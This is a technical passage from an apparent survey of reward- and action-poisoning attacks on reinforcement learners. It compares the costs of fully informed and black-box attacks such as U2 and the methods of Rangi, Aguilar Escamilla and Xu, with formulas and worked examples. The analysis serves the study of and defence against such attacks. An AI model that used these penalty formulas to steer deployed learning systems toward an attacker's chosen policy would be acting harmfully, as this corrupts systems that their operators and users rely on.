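The bound is lowest at a margin of about 1.28, where it is about nine times lower than at 0.1. These figures assume that the number of deviations is proportional to the square of the ratio. If it were proportional to the ratio itself, the best margin would be about 0.71, and the bound there would be only 2.3 times lower than at 0.1.

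With a bandit, the number of deviations follows from the learner's own rule. UCB, a standard algorithm, adds a bonus of 3σ√(log t / N) to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest sum. σ measures the noise in the rewards, t is the current round, and N is how many times the learner has pulled that arm. Suppose the target arm has a mean reward of 0.3, its only rival has a mean of 0.8, σ is 0.1, and there are 10,000 rounds. Once the learner has pulled the target arm many times, the target's bonus is negligible, and the learner returns to the rival only while the rival's bonus exceeds the margin.

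With a margin of 0.1, this takes about 83 pulls, ignoring noise in the averages. The attacker deducts 0.6 each time, or about 50 in total. With a margin of 1, one pull is enough, so the attacker deducts 1.5 once and doesn't have to interfere again. Both attacks use the benchmark formula, but the first deducts about 33 times as much in total as the second.

An attacker with less knowledge but a better margin could therefore beat the benchmark. Suppose the attacker in the two-state environment chooses a margin of 1.28 but, being unsure of the rewards, deducts 1 more than necessary each time. With the deviations in the table, its bound would be about 90, compared with 660 for the fully informed attacker who uses 0.1. (This leaves out the cost of gathering information.)

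The U2 theorem avoids this problem by using the same margin ε for both attackers, but a shared margin can still favour one of them. Errors in the estimated visit weights matter more when ε is large. An attacker who knows only that a weight of 0.5 is at least 0.4 has to deduct 0.05 more than one who knows the weight exactly when the margin is 0.1, and 0.64 more when it is 1.28. To measure how much larger the reward changes must be because of missing knowledge, a comparison would have to let each attacker use the margin that minimizes its own changes.

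Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, found a similar trade-off for bandits whose losses lie between 0 and 1 and follow no fixed distribution. The attacker raises the loss of every non-target arm to 1 and, where necessary, lowers the target arm's loss to keep it ahead by a gap that shrinks over time. For a learner whose regret grows with the square root of time, the gap in round t is t^(e − 1/2), where the attacker chooses e. With a larger e, the learner chooses other arms less often, but the attacker must change the target's loss more. With a million rounds and the constant in the learner's regret bound set to 1, the bound on the total change to the losses is about 1,004,000 for e = 0, 74,000 for e = 0.25, and 283,000 for e = 0.4.

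Rakhsha and colleagues used a margin of 0.1 in all their online simulations of such attacks, so their results don't show how much the margin matters in practice.

The most efficient attack sometimes changes the target's rewards too. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon et al., 2026) studies a UCB learner that starts from a log of past ratings. Before the learner goes live, the attacker can add fake records to this log, but each rating must be within the valid range. The most efficient attack is the one that needs the fewest fake records. If the target's true average is close to the lowest possible rating, the attacker can't push the rival options' averages far enough below it and has to raise the target's average too. In the most efficient attack, about two thirds of the fake records are top ratings for the target.

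Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the target has one rival. Over a million rounds, the formula of Zeng and colleagues gives roughly 59,000 fake records, of which about 40,000 promote the target. The attacker needs so many because genuine ratings dilute the fake ones. If the log already shows that the target's average is at least 0.3 above the minimum, about 330 ratings of 0 for the rival and one rating of 1 for the target are enough. This attacker acts only once, and its attack is measured by the number of fake records, so the result doesn't directly apply to Δ*. But the two-state environment has the same difficulty if rewards must lie between 0 and 1, because the target actions there already earn the minimum.

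Attackers who adapt to the learner's Q-table might do even better. The fast attacks of Zhang and colleagues suggest this but don't prove it, because their objective is to minimize the number of rounds in which the learner's policy differs from the target policy, and it doesn't penalize reward changes below the cap.

### Comparing bounds instead of costs

The claim that U2 nearly matches the benchmark rests on two upper bounds. With N deviations in T steps, the benchmark's average cost is at most (Δ_max + λ) · N/T. Once U2 has gathered its data, its average cost is at most (Δ_max + m + λ) · N/T, where m is the largest excess deduction the attacker will accept. The actual costs can be anywhere below these bounds, so the difference between the bounds, m · N/T, is not necessarily the added cost of attacking without full knowledge.

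Without λ, the benchmark deducts a total of 210 over 300 deviations split equally between the two states, although its bound is 360. An attack that deducts 0.1 more per deviation has a bound of 390. But if its larger penalties reduce the number of deviations to 240, again split equally, it deducts only 192 in total, less than the benchmark despite its higher bound.

Researchers would need to know the minimum attack cost for a fully informed attacker to show that lacking that knowledge adds little to the cost. To show that it adds a lot, they would need the minimum for an attacker without the knowledge. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove, under several conditions, that the cost of their black-box attack over T episodes is at most of order T^(3/4). Their white-box argument gives a bound of order √T against a learner whose regret grows with √T. Over 100 million episodes, the two bounds differ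 by a factor of 100, ignoring constants. But nobody has shown that a black-box attack must have the higher cost.

Comparisons between papers also tend to mix different learners and attack costs. A table in Rangi and colleagues' paper gives the attack cost as √T for a white-box attack and T log L + L√T for U2, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors. With T = 10,000 and L = 1,000, these come to 100 and about 169,000, but U2's total covers 1,000 learners, so its cost per learner is about 169. Rangi and colleagues note that they derived both formulas for a particular class of learners because they don't appear in the original papers.

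Researchers have proved lower bounds in several settings. For stored rewards, the bounds of Rakhsha and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues apply to every successful attack, but they give a minimum for the size of a single edit, not for the total change over a training run. For UCB with two arms, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that the attacker's total change must be at least about the gap between the arms plus ½σ√(log T), which is about 0.65 in the UCB example above. The single deduction of 1.5 is about 2.3 times this bound, while the total change made by the attack with a margin of 0.1 is more than 70 times the bound.

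Zeng and colleagues' upper and lower bounds match almost exactly when the target's average is close to the minimum rating. Ma and Zhou prove a lower bound for attackers who don't know which bandit algorithm they face, and report that it matches the growth rate of their own attack.

Rangi and colleagues give a lower bound on the interference needed by attackers who change both rewards and actions. The bound relies on a learner designed to withstand corruption, whose regret is at most of order √T + C², where C is the attacker's total interference. If C grows more slowly than √T, the learner's average regret still goes to zero, so it can't be following a bad target policy most of the time. A successful attack on this learner therefore requires total interference of at least order √T, but a learner without such protection might be misled with less.

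None of these results gives a lower bound on the total cost of attacks that change only the rewards of learners such as UCRL or Q-learning in environments with several states, so a black-box attack that comes close to Δ* could still be far from the best white-box attack.

### Whether anyone knows this much

One objection to this benchmark is that real attackers don't have full knowledge. Rakhsha and colleagues note in the U2 paper that a seller who posts fake reviews usually knows little about the market's dynamics or the platform's ranking algorithm, and they suggest that the threats described in earlier work may therefore be "pessimistic".

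Simulators are the clearest exception. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give the example of a learner trained on an untrusted simulator whose supplier can tamper with the rewards. The supplier knows the rewards and transitions because they are in its own code, and anyone can read the code of a public simulator. But an attacker with the code still has to compute Δ*, which requires values and visit weights for every state. Even in their white-box experiments on simulated control tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues had to use learned approximations of the environment.

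Δ* doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so public code for the algorithm doesn't help an attacker compute it. The code would be more useful for predicting each update to a Q-table. An insider may have access to both the code and the reward function, but in a recommendation system the transitions depend on how customers react, which even the company running the system can only estimate.

An attacker who can change rewards during training can usually learn how the environment works, even if they start with no knowledge of it. Rangi and colleagues describe a "man in the middle" who sits between the environment and the learner and sees every state, action and reward, such as a poacher who falsifies the feedback to drones patrolling a conservation area. Such an attacker can use these observations to estimate the rewards and transitions. The white-box assumption therefore reasonably describes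 an attacker who has been watching for a long time, provided the learner has tried every action often enough.

Another reply comes from security, where analysts normally assume that the attacker knows how a system works, since such details tend to leak. In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. This is a good reason to study fully informed attackers, but it doesn't make Δ* a measure of safety. If the benchmark attack succeeds with a budget of 360, an attacker needs no more than 360. This shows that the system is vulnerable, but not that it could withstand an attacker with a budget of only 100. To show that, the defender needs a lower bound on the budget required for any successful attack.

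Real cases of manipulated feedback don't show how realistic the white-box assumption is. Zeng and colleagues cite research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews, sometimes adding a commission. The sellers deliberately manipulated a signal that ranking systems can learn from, but they didn't need to know any transition probabilities. Their scheme also promoted the target, whereas Δ* only penalises the alternatives. Nor is it evidence that a reinforcement learner adopted a policy the sellers had chosen.

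The chatbot Tay is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite it as a real-world example right after describing a hypothetical chatbot that compliments a user and treats the user's angry reply as a negative reward. The hypothetical case is reward poisoning, because the user changes the score the chatbot gives its own remark. But Zhang and colleagues don't claim that Tay learned from rewards or that anyone altered them, and users can corrupt a program that picks up their phrases even if it has no reward signal. They also don't suggest that the users knew how Tay worked, so if anything, Tay shows how much damage people can do without inside knowledge.

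## How close attackers with less knowledge come

An attacker that doesn't know the environment can gather data first and then apply penalties close to Δ*, as Rakhsha and colleagues do with U2. Alternatively, it can deduct so much reward that the missing details no longer matter, as in the attack on unbounded rewards in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*.

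### Exploring with coin flips

In the U2 attack, L learners train one after another in the same environment, for T steps each. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of virtual assistants that separately learn their users' preferences. The attacker sees every state, action and reward, but nothing inside the learners. It uses the first learners to explore the environment and attacks only the rest. U2 starts without knowing the rewards or transitions, but its inputs include the discount factor, the starting distribution and a limit on how noisy the rewards are.

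During exploration, the attacker replaces every reward with a fair coin flip, 1 or 0, whatever the learner does. Every policy then scores 0.5, so a learner could repeat the same action forever without losing anything. To show that the learner must explore, the proof also uses its performance guarantee, which requires that in every environment, with probability at least 1 − β, the learner ends up with a policy whose score is within α of the best.

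For example, in the two-state environment with α = 0.01, B has a weight of at least 0.25 under any policy that switches there. If switching in B gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.54 instead of 0.5, every policy that switches there would beat every policy that doesn't by at least 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. If the probability were 0.46, the policies that switch there would lose by at least 0.01. A learner that has rarely switched in B can't distinguish either of these environments from the original, so it will tend to make the same choice in all three, and that choice is wrong in one of them. To keep its guarantee, the learner has to switch in B often enough to tell them apart.

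The noise is essential. If the attacker gave a reward of exactly 0.5 every time, a single try would rule out both alternatives, because a coin flip never gives 0.5.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner takes action a in state s at least

(g/α)² · 0.02·ℓ² / (log(8/δ) + 1.34·ℓ) times, where ℓ = log(δ/4β)

and g is the lowest weight of s under any policy that takes a there. With β = 0.001, δ = 1/8 and g = 0.25, this is about 17. The figure is very cautious. Telling a coin that pays with probability 0.54 from one that pays with probability 0.46, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, takes about 1,500 flips.

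### Penalties that allow for error

The attacker still sees the true rewards before it replaces them. After each learner, it averages these rewards for every action in every state and counts where each action led. If it has seen an action N times, the true mean reward is within u/√N of the average, and the true transition probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by at most w/√N in total. Here

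u = √(2σ² · log(2·|S|·|A|·L/p)),

w = √(2 · log(2·|S|·|A|·L/p) + 2·|S|·log 2),

σ is the limit on the noise, and p is the chance of error the attacker accepts. The environments that satisfy these limits make up the confidence set.

The attacker needs a penalty that works in every environment in the set. It therefore takes the formula for Δ* and gives each part its least favourable value:

Δ̂(s, a) = max(0, Q†_high(s, a) − V†_low(s) + ε/μ_low(s)).

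The attack computes V†_low by repeatedly updating the target policy's value, using the worst possible reward and transitions at each update. It finds the other two quantities with the same procedure. In this phase, it leaves rewards for target actions unchanged, as Δ* does.

Suppose the attacker in the two-state environment has seen each of the four choices 3 million times, with p = 0.05, σ = 1, ε = 0.1 and 100 million learners in all. It then knows each reward to within 0.004 and each transition probability to within 0.002. If its estimates are exactly right, Q†_high for staying in B is 1.008, V†_low is −0.008 and μ_low is 0.499. The penalty for staying in B is therefore 1.216, compared with 1.2 for an attacker who knows everything.

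The attacker stops exploring when it can guarantee that no deduction exceeds Δ* by more than m. It bases this decision on a general bound on the excess instead of the excess itself. With m = 0.1, it stops after about 3 million observations of each choice, when the actual excess is only 0.016.

An attacker who has already watched other learners can skip exploration. Rakhsha and colleagues show that it can compute the same robust penalty from the old data, and that the excess over Δ* shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of observations. The excess depends on how often the rarest action appears in the data. Even a long record may contain few examples of some actions, because ordinary learners soon stop taking actions that earn little.

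### How many learners exploration takes

Write n for the number of visits to each choice that the coin-flip argument guarantees, which is 17 in the example, and N₀ for the number of observations of each choice that are certain to satisfy the stopping rule. With probability at least 1 − 2p, exploration takes at most

k₀ = 8 · log(1/p) + 4N₀/n

learners. The 4 is there because the visit guarantee holds for each learner with probability of only one half, and the proof then counts on a quarter of the learners to be safe. N₀ is the largest of three terms. In the example, the largest is

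((8u + 16γw · (range of rewards)) / ((1 − γ)² · m))²,

or about 19.8 million. This gives a k₀ of about 4.7 million learners.

N₀ rises quickly with the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, it is about 94 billion in the same environment, because errors build up over a longer horizon and the target policy gives B a weight of only 0.05. Halving m quadruples the term above.

The main theorem bounds U2's cost per step, averaged over all L learners. With probability at least 1 − 4p, or 80% in the example, it is at most

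(k₀/L) · (R_max + σ√(2 · log(2k₀T/p)) + 1 + λ) + (Δ_max + m + λ) · N/T.

R_max is the largest absolute reward in the environment, λ is the penalty for each off-target step, and N is the number of mistakes that a learner's guarantee allows. The first term covers exploration and the second covers the attack.

Suppose N is 300, T is 10,000 and λ is 1. The second term, which covers the attack phase, is then 0.069, compared with 0.066 for the benchmark, so "near-matching" is a fair description of that term. But the exploration term is 0.49, even when spread over 100 million learners, which makes the full bound more than eight times the benchmark's. Reducing the exploration term to 0.003, the difference between the two attack-phase figures, would take about 20 billion learners.

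The 4.7 million figure comes from the constants in a proof, and real learners may explore far more than the proof guarantees. A learner that responds to coin flips by acting at random tries each of the four choices about 2,500 times in 10,000 steps, and about 1,200 such learners would satisfy the stopping rule. If the true rewards contain no noise, each exploratory step adds 1 to the attack cost on average, half from the changed reward and half from λ. Spread over 100 million learners, exploration then adds about 0.00001 per step, and 400,000 learners would be enough to keep it to 0.003.

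The estimates of 1,200 and 4.7 million differ by a factor of almost 4,000. Only experiments could show where actual learning algorithms fall, and the U2 preprint contains none. Its theorem shows that the disadvantage of missing knowledge disappears with enough learners, but nobody has measured how many are needed.

U2 also isn't designed to teach the exploratory learners the target policy, so an attacker who cares about one particular learner, or has only a few to attack, needs a different method.

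### Penalties that ignore the transitions

Rangi and colleagues attack a single learner that trains in episodes of H steps. Their attacker estimates only the mean rewards, not the transitions. It knows a limit on the mean rewards in advance and can report any number to the learner as the reward.

When the learner takes a target action, the attacker leaves the reward alone. When the learner takes any other action in state s at step h, the attacker reports

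low(s, π†(s)) − ε + (H − h) · (lowest low − highest high).

Here "low" and "high" are the lower and upper confidence limits on a mean reward, and the last bracket takes the extremes over all states and actions. The formula makes the target action better even if it is followed by the lowest possible reward on every remaining step and a non-target action is followed by the highest, so the attacker doesn't have to know where either action leads.

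In the two-state environment with ten-step episodes, no discounting and a margin of ε = 0.1 between Q-values, an attacker who knows the whole environment deducts 1.1 when the learner stays in B. An attacker who knows the rewards but not the transitions must assume that staying in B at the first step could lead to nine more rewards of 1, and so deducts 10.1. The third row below is for an attacker near the end of 10,000 episodes who has seen each non-target action 30 times. With σ = 1, the confidence limits for those actions are 1.35 above and below the averages, which here equal the true means.

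| What the attacker knows | Deduction for staying in B at step 1 | Deduction at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Rewards only | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| Estimated rewards | about 34 | about 1.2 |

The limits for non-target actions shrink only when the learner takes those actions, and a successful attack teaches it to avoid them. The attacker may therefore have to keep making large deductions throughout training.

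The theorem applies to learners whose regret grows with √T, where T now counts episodes. The attacker's total change to their rewards also grows with √T, apart from logarithmic factors. According to Rangi and colleagues, not knowing the environment increases this total by a factor of √(log T). That factor describes only growth with T, so it leaves out the length of an episode, which accounts for most of the difference between 1.1 and 34. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a learner that receives −33 for an action may need fewer tries to give it up.

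The theorem assumes that the learner has low regret when nobody attacks it. But under this attack, the reward for a non-target action changes between visits as the attacker updates its estimates, and a regret guarantee for an environment with fixed rewards doesn't necessarily hold when rewards drift. This problem doesn't arise in U2's attack phase, because the attacker computes the penalties once and keeps them.

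Rangi and colleagues point out that an attacker could also repeat their method on each of L learners, at a total cost of order L√T, which would avoid U2's exploration cost. This is clearly better when L is small. When L is very large, U2's exploration cost per learner is almost zero, and its penalties in the attack phase are close to the smallest possible. Rangi and colleagues' method works without knowledge of the transitions, which adds to its cost every time a learner deviates, however many learners there are.

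### When the attacker also controls actions

Rangi and colleagues propose an attack for rewards between 0 and 1 that replaces non-target actions and reports a reward of 0 for them. The attacker needs to know only the target policy and the lowest permitted reward, so it has nothing to estimate.

Each time the learner deviates from the target action, it loses that action's reward. The bounds on the number of replaced actions and on the total change to the rewards are therefore both of order √T divided by the smallest mean reward of any target action. The attack is reasonably efficient if that reward is 0.25, as in the stay-or-switch example, but both bounds are 25 times as large if it is 0.01. In the two-state environment the reward is 0, and the attack fails because the learner receives 0 whatever it does.

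This is the strongest argument that knowledge of the environment adds little. The lower bound of order √T, which rests on a learner built to withstand corruption, applies to any attacker, however well informed. Against the learners that are hardest to attack, the amount of corruption an attack needs therefore grows at the same rate with or without knowledge of the environment. The result doesn't extend to attackers who can change only rewards, and it doesn't compare constant factors.

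### Steering first, then penalising

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues designed their black-box attack for a single learner in a linear MDP. The attacker knows the features of every state and action but not the reward weights or the transitions. It also needs to know something about the learner, because the black-box theorem assumes a model-based learner of the UCRL type, while their white-box result covers any no-regret learner.

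In the first stage, the attacker replaces all rewards to make the target policy look best. For each step of an episode, it looks for weights w_h that give the target action a higher score φ · w_h than every other action, in every state of a chosen set. This search depends only on the features φ. The attacker multiplies the weights by the number of states to get q_h, then sets each reward so that the reward plus the expected value of the next state equals φ · q_h. The expected value depends on the transitions, so the attacker estimates it by regression from the states that the learner reaches. The attacker stops adjusting the rewards when the estimates are good enough to guarantee the target action a certain lead over the other actions.

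In the two-state environment, with a separate feature for each choice, this gives a reward of 0.25 for target actions and −0.25 for other actions at the last step. At earlier steps, the rewards are 0 for target actions and −0.5 for other actions. The theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1, which the attacker can achieve by adding the same constant to all rewards at a given step.

The learner then settles on the target policy, and the attacker records the true rewards this policy earns. In the second stage, the attacker uses this record to estimate Q† and computes penalties for the non-target actions. It also gradually corrects the rewards for target actions to offset the false ones it gave for them in the first stage.

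The record used in this second stage contains only episodes in which the learner followed the target policy, so it gives information about other actions only if their features overlap with those of target actions. In a tabular environment they don't overlap, so the attacker's upper bound on the value of a non-target action never tightens. In long episodes, the penalty needed to cover that uncertainty can exceed the method's maximum.

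The other weak step is the proof's assumption that clipping can only lower a non-target reward. After subtracting a penalty, the attacker clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, which raises any reward that the penalty has pushed below 0. In the two-state environment, a penalty of 1.1 on staying in B gives −0.1, which clipping raises to 0, so staying in B ties with the target action. The theorem therefore needs the further condition that no penalty pushes a reward below 0.

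### Where T^(3/4) comes from

If the first stage lasts T₁ episodes, the bound on the total change is of order

H·T₁ + d^(3/2) · H^(5/2) · |S| · (√(T·T₁) + T/√T₁),

where d is the number of features. A longer first stage gives better estimates, which shrinks the last term. But it also leaves the learner with more misleading experience, which increases the term before it. The two are equal when T₁ = √T, and both are then T^(3/4). For 100 million episodes, the best first stage has 10,000 episodes, and each term is 1 million. With a first stage of 1,000 episodes, the terms are about 0.3 million and 3.2 million.

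Both terms come from a bound on the learner's regret in the second stage, a bound that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues assume rather than prove. The theorem also assumes that the first stage reaches its guarantee after roughly √T₁ episodes, that the second stage finds penalties with a large enough margin, and that the learner never leaves the chosen set of states. If either stage fails, the algorithm returns "non-attackable". They note that this result means only that their construction failed with the available data, and that another attack might still work.

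The other factors in the bound are also large. In the two-state environment with ten-step episodes, d is 4 and the factor in front of T^(3/4) is about 5,000. Even if all hidden constants are 1, the bound improves on changing every reward by 1 only after about 66 billion episodes.

The experiments use a simpler version of the attack. Up to step 5,000, the attacker collects data while making small changes to the rewards based on how far the learner's policy is from the target. It then estimates the environment, solves the optimization problem for the penalties, and changes rewards only when the learner disagrees with the target policy.

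Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested this version alongside their white-box attack and an attack from Xu and Singh's *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They ran 20 trials each for environments they classified as vulnerable and as robust, with up to 20,000 episodes per trial. In their plots, the total change to the rewards flattens in the vulnerable environments and keeps rising in the robust ones. But they don't report the difference between the three attacks as numbers, and their published success rates are for the white-box attack alone, so the experiments don't provide a figure for how close the black-box attack comes.

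### Learners that use neural networks

For deep reinforcement learning, nobody knows the lowest cost of a white-box attack, so there is no equivalent of Δ* to compare with. Researchers instead fix the attacker's budget and measure how much the attack changes the learner's behaviour or how badly the learner performs afterwards.

VA2C-P, the attack of Sun and colleagues, targets learners that adjust a policy network directly. It can poison only a limited number of training iterations, so it estimates how easily an update could change the learner's policy and poisons the iterations where the policy is least stable. Rakhsha and colleagues describe its performance as strong against several standard algorithms, including REINFORCE, A2C and PPO. They point out that the evidence is empirical and that the attack works only on this family of learners, while U2 comes with a proof for any efficient learner.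 However, U2 needs a table of states that the learners visit many times, which deep learners usually don't have.

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2023) assumes an attacker who knows neither the learning algorithm nor the environment's dynamics. The attacker designs a false reward function under which a bad policy looks good, and changes rewards on only a small fraction of training steps. The attacks made algorithms such as DQN, PPO and SAC perform poorly in standard control tasks. This is easier than making them learn a particular target policy, because many policies are bad.

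Xu and Singh's later attack aims at a particular policy. They measure its efficiency by the average distance between the learner's actions and the target actions, the expected total change to the rewards, and the largest single change. These measures make the budget explicit, but they don't always show which of two attacks is better. For example, an attack with an average distance of 0.05 and a total change of 1,000 is neither better nor worse than one with a distance of 0.1 and a total change of 500. Xu and Singh prove that, under certain conditions, their attack is optimal within their own framework, but not that it is optimal among all attacks.

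*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) studies an attacker who can read the stored dataset but doesn't know which algorithm will learn from it. The attacker finds a good policy and a bad policy that the data cover, then changes the recorded rewards so that the bad one looks good and the good one looks bad. A budget limits both the change to each record and the total change. Xu and colleagues found the attack effective against several leading offline algorithms. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, could compute the smallest successful edit for a tabular learner because they knew exactly how it would use the data.

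In each of these studies, a good result shows that an attacker without full knowledge can do serious damage within a stated budget. None of them shows how much smaller a fully informed attacker's budget could have been. Beating an earlier attack doesn't show this either, because both attacks could be far from the best possible one.

### Attacks on actions

Liu and Lai's 2021 work on action poisoning contains a similar pair of attacks. The attacker replaces the learner's action before the environment responds, and the size of the attack is measured by the number of replacements. When the learner chooses a non-target action, the white-box attacker sometimes substitutes the worst action available, so that the learner's choice seems to lead to a bad result. The black-box attacker doesn't know which action is worst, so it estimates this from lower confidence bounds on the actions' values.

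Liu and Lai prove that, against any learner with sufficiently low regret, the number of replacements the black-box attack needs grows more slowly than training time. Against UCB-H, a form of Q-learning that adds a bonus for uncertainty, it grows only logarithmically. As with reward poisoning, these growth rates don't show how close the black-box attack's number of replacements is to the white-box attack's.

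The table lists the attacks by what the attacker knows at the start. Growth rates omit constants and logarithmic factors other than log L. T counts steps in the first two rows and episodes in the next four.

| Attack | Initial knowledge | Victim | Growth of total cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark penalty Δ* | Rewards and transitions | Any learner with a performance guarantee | √T if regret grows with √T | Proof and small simulations |
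| U2, Rakhsha and colleagues | Neither rewards nor transitions | L learners in sequence | T·log L for exploration, then L√T | Proof |
| Reward attack, Rangi and colleagues | A limit on mean rewards | One learner with √T regret | √T | Proof |
| Reward and action attack, Rangi and colleagues | The lowest permitted reward | One learner with √T regret | √T | Proof, with a lower bound of the same order |
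| White-box attack, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | Rewards, transitions and features | Any no-regret learner | √T if regret grows with √T | Proof and control tasks |
| Black-box attack, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | Features | One UCRL-type learner | T^(3/4) | Conditional proof, and plots for a simplified version |
| Black-box action attack, Liu and Lai | Neither rewards nor transitions | One learner with low regret | Slower than training time | Proof |
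| VA2C-P, Sun and colleagues | The learner's model, or neither model nor environment | Deep policy-based learners | No rate | Experiments |
| Online attacks, Xu and co-authors | Neither algorithm nor dynamics | Deep online learners | No general rate | Experiments and some theory |
| Offline attack, Xu, Gumaste and Singh | The dataset | Deep offline learners | No rate | Experiments |
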